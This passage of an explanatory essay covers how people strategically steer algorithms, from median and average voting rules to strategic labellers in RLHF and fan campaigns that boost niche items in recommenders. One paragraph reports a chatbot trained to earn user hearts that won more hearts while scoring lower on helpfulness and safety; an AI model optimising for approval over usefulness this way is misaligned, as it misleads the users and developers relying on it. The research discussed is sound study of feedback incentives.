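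Committing to a rule is harder than announcing it. After one refusal, a shop that believes the buyer has a low value would earn more by cutting the price at once than by repeating it 18 more times. A buyer who expects the shop to give in will refuse, which returns them both to the game without commitment, where the shop earned 0.45. Buyers may believe that a large exchange will stick to a published algorithm, but they probably won't believe the same of a shop that sends out coupons whenever sales are slow.

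Users have trouble committing too. Bidding software can hold out for a price of 0.1, but a person who wants the item may give in. In the feed, the user's strategy works only if system 2 controls whether to engage, but in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, system 1 can take the next item before system 2 can intervene. If the user impulsively opened half of all tempting items, they couldn't get below the 40% threshold however far ahead they planned. Shirali's critical horizon is therefore best read as a minimum requirement, because it measures foresight and assumes self-control.

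Some users get to move first by acting together. Zrnic and colleagues describe ride-share drivers who all log off at the same time, wait for the platform's algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then log back on. A driver who logged off alone would probably just lose the fare.

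## When many people steer one shared model

A chatbot usually has one default style for everyone, unlike a personalised feed, which can show each user something different. The chatbot's developers therefore have to combine feedback from people who disagree. The best feedback for each person to give then depends on what feedback the others give, as well as on how the system learns from it.

### Averages and medians

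Suppose three people share an assistant and want its answers to have lengths of 2, 4 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. If the system averages their reports, honest reports give 5. The person who wants 4 can get it by reporting 1 instead, because (2 + 1 + 9)/3 = 4.

The other two can exaggerate as well. If everyone steers, they end up reporting 0, 2 and 10, and nobody can do better by changing their report. The average is again 4, but a system that took the reports at face value would overestimate how much these people disagree.

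If the system takes the median, honest reports give 4 and nobody has a reason to lie. The person who wants 2 can change the result only by reporting more than 4, and the person who wants 9 can change it only by reporting less than 4. Either change would move the result further from what that person wants.

Moulin showed in 1980 that medians work this way when people have single-peaked preferences, meaning each person has one ideal point and likes outcomes less the further they are from it in either direction. Suppose instead that the person who wants 9 would accept a one-line answer as second best and doesn't want anything in between. They can report 2, which moves the median from 4 to 2.

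Many choices don't lie along a line. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if a deterministic voting rule can produce three or more outcomes and people may rank them in any order, the rule sometimes rewards lying unless it is a dictatorship, which always picks one fixed person's favourite.

### How human feedback trains a chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to turn a language model into a helpful assistant. People called labellers see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Engineers then fit a reward model, a program that gives each response a score r, usually on the assumption that

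$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

This is the softmax choice rule with two options. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score highly, without letting it differ too much from its starting version.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists three assumptions behind RLHF: people have preferences about the responses, labelling reveals those preferences, and the reward model can learn them. A labeller who answers in order to change the model undermines the second assumption, even if the other two hold.

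Developers often pool everyone's labels to train one reward model. If labellers with different tastes compare every pair of responses equally often, the model ranks each response by the share of its comparisons that it wins, a voting rule known as the Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that this can give labellers a reason to misreport their preferences.

Suppose three labellers rank four responses from best to worst as ABCD, BACD and CBAD. Each response takes part in nine pairwise comparisons. B wins seven and A wins six, so B comes first. But if the labeller who prefers A falsely ranks B last, reporting ADCB, then B wins only five and A still wins six, so A comes first.

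### What one strategic labeller can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that estimate a separate reward function for each labeller and then choose one policy for everyone. The paper calls a method strategyproof if, whatever the other labellers do, no labeller can expect to like the final policy more by labelling as if they had different tastes than by labelling honestly.

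They show that two existing methods fail this test. Their example for one of them, which picks the policy with the highest total reward, has two labellers and two possible policies. Let the policies be two styles of answer, which differ in detail and warmth:

| | Detail | Warmth | Total reward if both are honest | Total reward the system sees after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
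| Style B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

One labeller values only detail and the other only warmth. If both label honestly, the system chooses style A, which gives each a payoff of 0.5. If the labeller who values detail pretends to dislike warmth just as strongly, the system chooses style B, which raises the liar's payoff to 0.75 and lowers the other labeller's to 0. In a similar example, the same lie also works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that tries to protect whoever is worst off. The liar appears to get nothing from style A, so the method switches to style B to help them.

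In the worst case, a single liar can destroy nearly all the value of the policy. Suppose ten labellers each value style A at 1 and style B at 0, while an eleventh values A at 0 and B at 0.01. The eleventh pretends to care about a feature of B that nobody really cares about, and exaggerates until the system estimates that B is worth slightly more than 10 to that labeller. The system then switches to B, and the total value to the labellers falls from 10 to 0.01.

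This works only if the system allows for one person to care ten times as much as anyone else. The paper's construction relies on the same imbalance, since each honest labeller has much weaker preferences than the method allows. Lowering the maximum preference strength that the method allows would stop a lone liar from outvoting the rest.

Without such a limit, a labeller can exaggerate how much they care just by answering more consistently. Under the formula above, someone whose scores for two responses differ by 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, while someone whose scores differ by 10 almost always does.

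### The price of strategyproofness

A strategyproof method, meaning one that never rewards lying, can be far from the best for the group. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, no such method can guarantee more than 1/k of the highest possible total payoff, however much data it has.

Suppose ten labellers each have a different favourite response, worth 1 to them, and the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. Every other response is worth almost nothing to them. The shared second choice gives a total value of 9.9. But a version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem that allows for randomness implies that a strategyproof method must let one labeller decide, choose between two responses fixed in advance, or pick at random among rules of these kinds. A labeller who decides will pick their own favourite, for a total of about 1. If there are many possible responses, two fixed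 in advance are unlikely to include the shared second choice.

If no response is worth less than zero to anyone, letting a randomly chosen labeller decide guarantees 1/k on average, so the bound can't be improved. But the bound describes the worst case, and letting one labeller decide loses very little when labellers mostly agree.

### A median of reward functions

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the system can set every feature of its behaviour independently of the others. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows (an MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes the labels most probable):

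1. Estimate how much weight each labeller puts on each feature.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights around each estimate.
3. For every plausible combination, take the median weight on each feature across labellers.
4. Score each policy by the worst result it could have under any of these medians.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

With unlimited data, this amounts to a majority vote on each feature. If the median weight on warmth is positive, the system makes its answers as warm as it can, and otherwise as cold as it can. Each vote has only two outcomes, so nobody gains by lying. A labeller who wants detail no longer has a reason to pretend to dislike warmth, because the two features don't compete. In practice, features often do compete. For example, a detailed answer can't also be very short.

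With limited data, errors in the estimates can flip the result on a feature, which leaves a small incentive to lie. If there are d features and each labeller makes n comparisons, the most a labeller can gain is roughly proportional to

$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where κ is smaller when the comparisons better cover all the policies the system might learn. Four times as many comparisons therefore halve the possible gain.

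With $k$ labellers who each make $n$ comparisons, the policy's average payoff is at most about $\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}$ below the best possible, leaving out constants and a similar coverage factor. Adding labellers shrinks the first term but increases the second. If the number of labellers doubles, each has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same.

The proof of this guarantee relies on the median weight being close to the average in any large group, which isn't true when tastes are lopsided. Suppose 60% of labellers like emoji with a weight of 1 and 40% dislike them with a weight of −3. The median is 1, so the algorithm uses emoji, although the average payoff from them is −0.6. Recruiting more labellers doesn't help. The guarantee holds if tastes are spread evenly around the average, but otherwise a mild majority can override a minority that cares much more.

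### Weighting labellers by their accuracy

Developers may collect labels in rounds, for example every week, which gives labellers time to build up influence. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, model labellers who report how likely they think one response is to be better than another. The system combines the reports and later finds out from customers' experience which response was better. Each labeller wants the most total weight in the combined reports across all rounds.

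Regret here is the system's total squared error minus that of the most accurate labeller. If the system averages the labellers' probabilities with equal weight, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Suppose one labeller always gives the right answer a probability of 100%, and another always gives it 50%. The average is 75%, so the system's squared error is 0.0625 in every round. The first labeller's error is zero, so regret after T rounds is 0.0625T.

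Hao and Duan's mechanism reduces each labeller's weight after every round, multiplying it by

$$1 - \alpha \times (\text{the labeller's average squared error in that round})$$

where α is a step size that they set lower when there are more rounds. They prove that regret then grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$. In the two-labeller example it comes to:

| Rounds | Regret with equal weights | Regret with reweighting |
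|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.25 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 625 | 25 |

Labellers scored by squared error also do best by reporting honestly. A labeller who thinks the first response is better with probability 0.6 expects an error of 0.24 from reporting 0.6 and 0.28 from reporting 0.8. Other ways of scoring labellers can encourage exaggeration. In an example from *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), a longer paper by Hao and Duan, a labeller gets a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the truth (1 if the first response is better, 0 if not), 0.5 for one within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The same labeller expects a weight of 0.3 from reporting 0.6 and 0.6 from reporting 0.8.

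The 2024 paper also finds that the median doesn't keep labellers honest. This is consistent with Moulin's result, because his voters care how close the outcome is to their ideal, while these labellers want the system to select their own report. The 2026 paper drops the claim about honesty, but shows that the median still has regret proportional to T because it doesn't identify the most accurate labeller over time.

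The main limitation of reweighting is that it needs a correct answer to arrive later. The 2026 paper gives the example of a navigation app that checks drivers' reports against road sensors, and notes that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks have no comparable check. For questions of taste, the "correct" answer might be whatever most customers prefer. The mechanism would then reward labellers for predicting the majority and reduce the influence of those who faithfully reported a minority taste.

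Kleine Buening and colleagues object that labellers care about what the trained model does, not just about their influence on the estimates. This matters most over time, because a labeller could answer honestly for a year to build up weight, then use it on the one question they care about. Hao and Duan assume that labellers want only the weight, so their labellers would never do this.

Their model is still the only one of these with any planning over time. In the averaging example and in Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, people choose a misreport once, before the system has learned anything. None of the models includes a user like the one in the word search, who gives a false answer to get a better next question. Such labellers could exist, because the responses they compare may come from the latest version of the system, which their earlier labels helped to train.

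### Rating buttons in chatbots

Chatbot users can also give feedback directly, but they rarely do. In a nine-week study of a chatbot for software developers, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that people pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of some 36,000 turns. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot receive a heart. Someone who gave every message a heart would therefore send about as many hearts as a thousand typical users.

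Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, so a person who gave 100 hearts would account for at most about 0.1% of the positive examples. One rating changes a shared model very little, whereas one skip in a personal feed can change the next ten videos. Any benefit from the rating also goes mostly to other people. An individual therefore has little reason to plan their ratings, and no one seems to have published a measurement of how many people do.

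In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), some participants who wanted to report something potentially harmful didn't use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, especially if they assumed the buttons only recorded a vote. The people who do press them may also be unusual. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) points out that users who rate Claude's responses are self-selected and may mostly rate responses that were very good or very bad.

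Sincere ratings can be misleading too. Han and colleagues trained versions of the chatbot partly to earn hearts. The version with the strongest incentive received 28% more hearts in a live test but scored lower on helpfulness and safety. Too much of this training also produced repetitive closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a related problem with thumbs-up ratings. Users often don't rate a clarifying question but do rate the final answer, so a model trained to predict their ratings scores long answers above useful questions. The developers therefore don't train directly on these predictions and use them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate responses. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes filtering and weighting ordinary users' comparisons by quality before training on them, which could also limit the harm from people who deliberately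 corrupt feedback.

### Groups that boost suppressed items

A group can have influence that its members lack individually. Fedorova and colleagues model a recommender that keeps a few common patterns from a large table of ratings and discards the weaker ones. A small group's unusual tastes may be among the discarded patterns, and the recommender then shows the group's members popular items they don't like.

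Suppose 100 people each rate a bestseller 1, and nine others each rate a niche book 1. In this simple case, a pattern's strength (its singular value) is the square root of the number of people who share it, which gives 10 for the bestseller and 3 for the niche book. If the recommender keeps only patterns stronger than 4, it recommends the bestseller to everyone.

Now suppose some of the bestseller's fans rate the niche book 0.8, although they have no interest in it:

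| Bestseller fans who join in | What the recommender does | What the nine niche readers get |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or fewer | Discards the niche pattern | The bestseller |
| 13 to 71 | Keeps both patterns | The niche book |
| 72 or more | Merges the two patterns into one | The bestseller |

The campaign can fail if too many people join, because ratings for the two books then look too similar. Participants must also rate the niche book lower than their own favourite, or the system will start recommending the niche book to them.

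Fedorova and colleagues prove that a campaign makes some people better off and nobody worse off under certain conditions. Roughly, the extra ratings must lift the niche pattern above the cut-off without making the participants look like niche readers. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The example above, where every participant likes the same bestseller, doesn't meet them, but the campaign still works. It helps only readers who want the boosted book, so other minorities still get poor recommendations.

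The platform gains too. If its goal is accuracy, it now serves 109 people well instead of 100. If its goal is engagement, it benefits from the extra ratings. The engagement result follows almost by definition, because the model counts insincere activity as a benefit. The model also leaves out the participants' time and effort. Even so, it shows that a protest against an algorithm doesn't have to hurt the company that runs it.

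### An experiment with book recommendations

Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea with data from Goodreads, a site where readers list and review books. They trained a small language model on the histories of 85,238 users. For each user, the model was given four young-adult books published in 2015 and had to pick the two that the user had added to their shelf. It got at least one right for 98.8% of test users, but when the options for readers of less popular books included popular ones, it nearly always chose the popular ones.

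The researchers then simulated a campaign for ten little-known authors. They altered the records of 80% of the users whose correct recommendations included one of the 30 most popular books. Each of these users added one of the ten authors' 2015 books to their shelf, along with earlier books by one, three or seven of the authors.

Before the campaign, the model recommended the right book in 47 of 149 cases where a test user had one of the ten books on their shelf. After the smallest version of the campaign, it did so in 145. Overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

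The improvement is large, but hardly any real campaign could recruit 80% of mainstream readers. Fedorova and colleagues expect smaller groups to succeed too, but the resources needed for retraining limited how many versions they could test. Overall accuracy may also be a poor measure of whether the model started recommending these books to readers who didn't want them, since the ten books were probably rare among the options in the general test.

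Their survey of 100 platform users shows that people try to keep content from reaching others as well as to promote it. Twenty people had interacted with content to promote it, and 16 of them said they were supporting sources they liked or thought deserved support. Twenty had avoided content. Eight of them wanted to stop something harmful from spreading, and seven mentioned politics.

While 92 respondents believed that their interactions affected their own recommendations, only 57 believed that they affected other people's. People who don't know they have this influence can't take it into account, so campaigns may need to explain how the system works as well as ask for help.

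### Campaigns in simulations and in the field

Much smaller groups can succeed if they only want more people to see an item. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, simulated fans who each added the same song to a playlist they owned. They used Spotify playlists to train a public version of a recommender from the streaming service Deezer. When fans coordinated where to place the song, as few as 60 playlists could get it recommended up to 25 times as often as its share of the playlists would suggest. Putting it in the same position in every playlist had little effect.

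Other recommendations mostly stayed the same. Even when the group controlled more than 3% of playlists, fewer than 15% of the song's recommendations replaced a song that would have been relevant. But in the simulation, every fan follows instructions, and the results don't show whether listeners liked the song.

Fans organise on a large scale to influence algorithms. For *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024), Xiao, Zheng and colleagues spent two years studying online fan communities, including 43 core fans who mobilise millions of others. These organisers build a shared understanding of how algorithms work, persuade other fans to take part, and adapt their campaigns to different platforms. The study is good evidence that coordinated steering happens, but it doesn't measure how much the steering changes recommendations.

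The closest evidence from a field experiment comes from *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which studied a platform's temporary campaign to promote social good. The campaign changed what people engaged with, and the recommender learned from their behaviour. As a result, the platform became more engaging and stayed so after the campaign ended. A brief change in many people's behaviour can therefore have lasting, unintended effects, and a user-led campaign might have similar ones.

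Groups with different goals can also undermine each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) describes this in experiments with two groups acting on the same system. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extends the theory to any number of groups, each with its own strategy and goal. A group's best campaign then depends on what the other groups do, just as a person's best report depended on other people's reports when the system averaged them.
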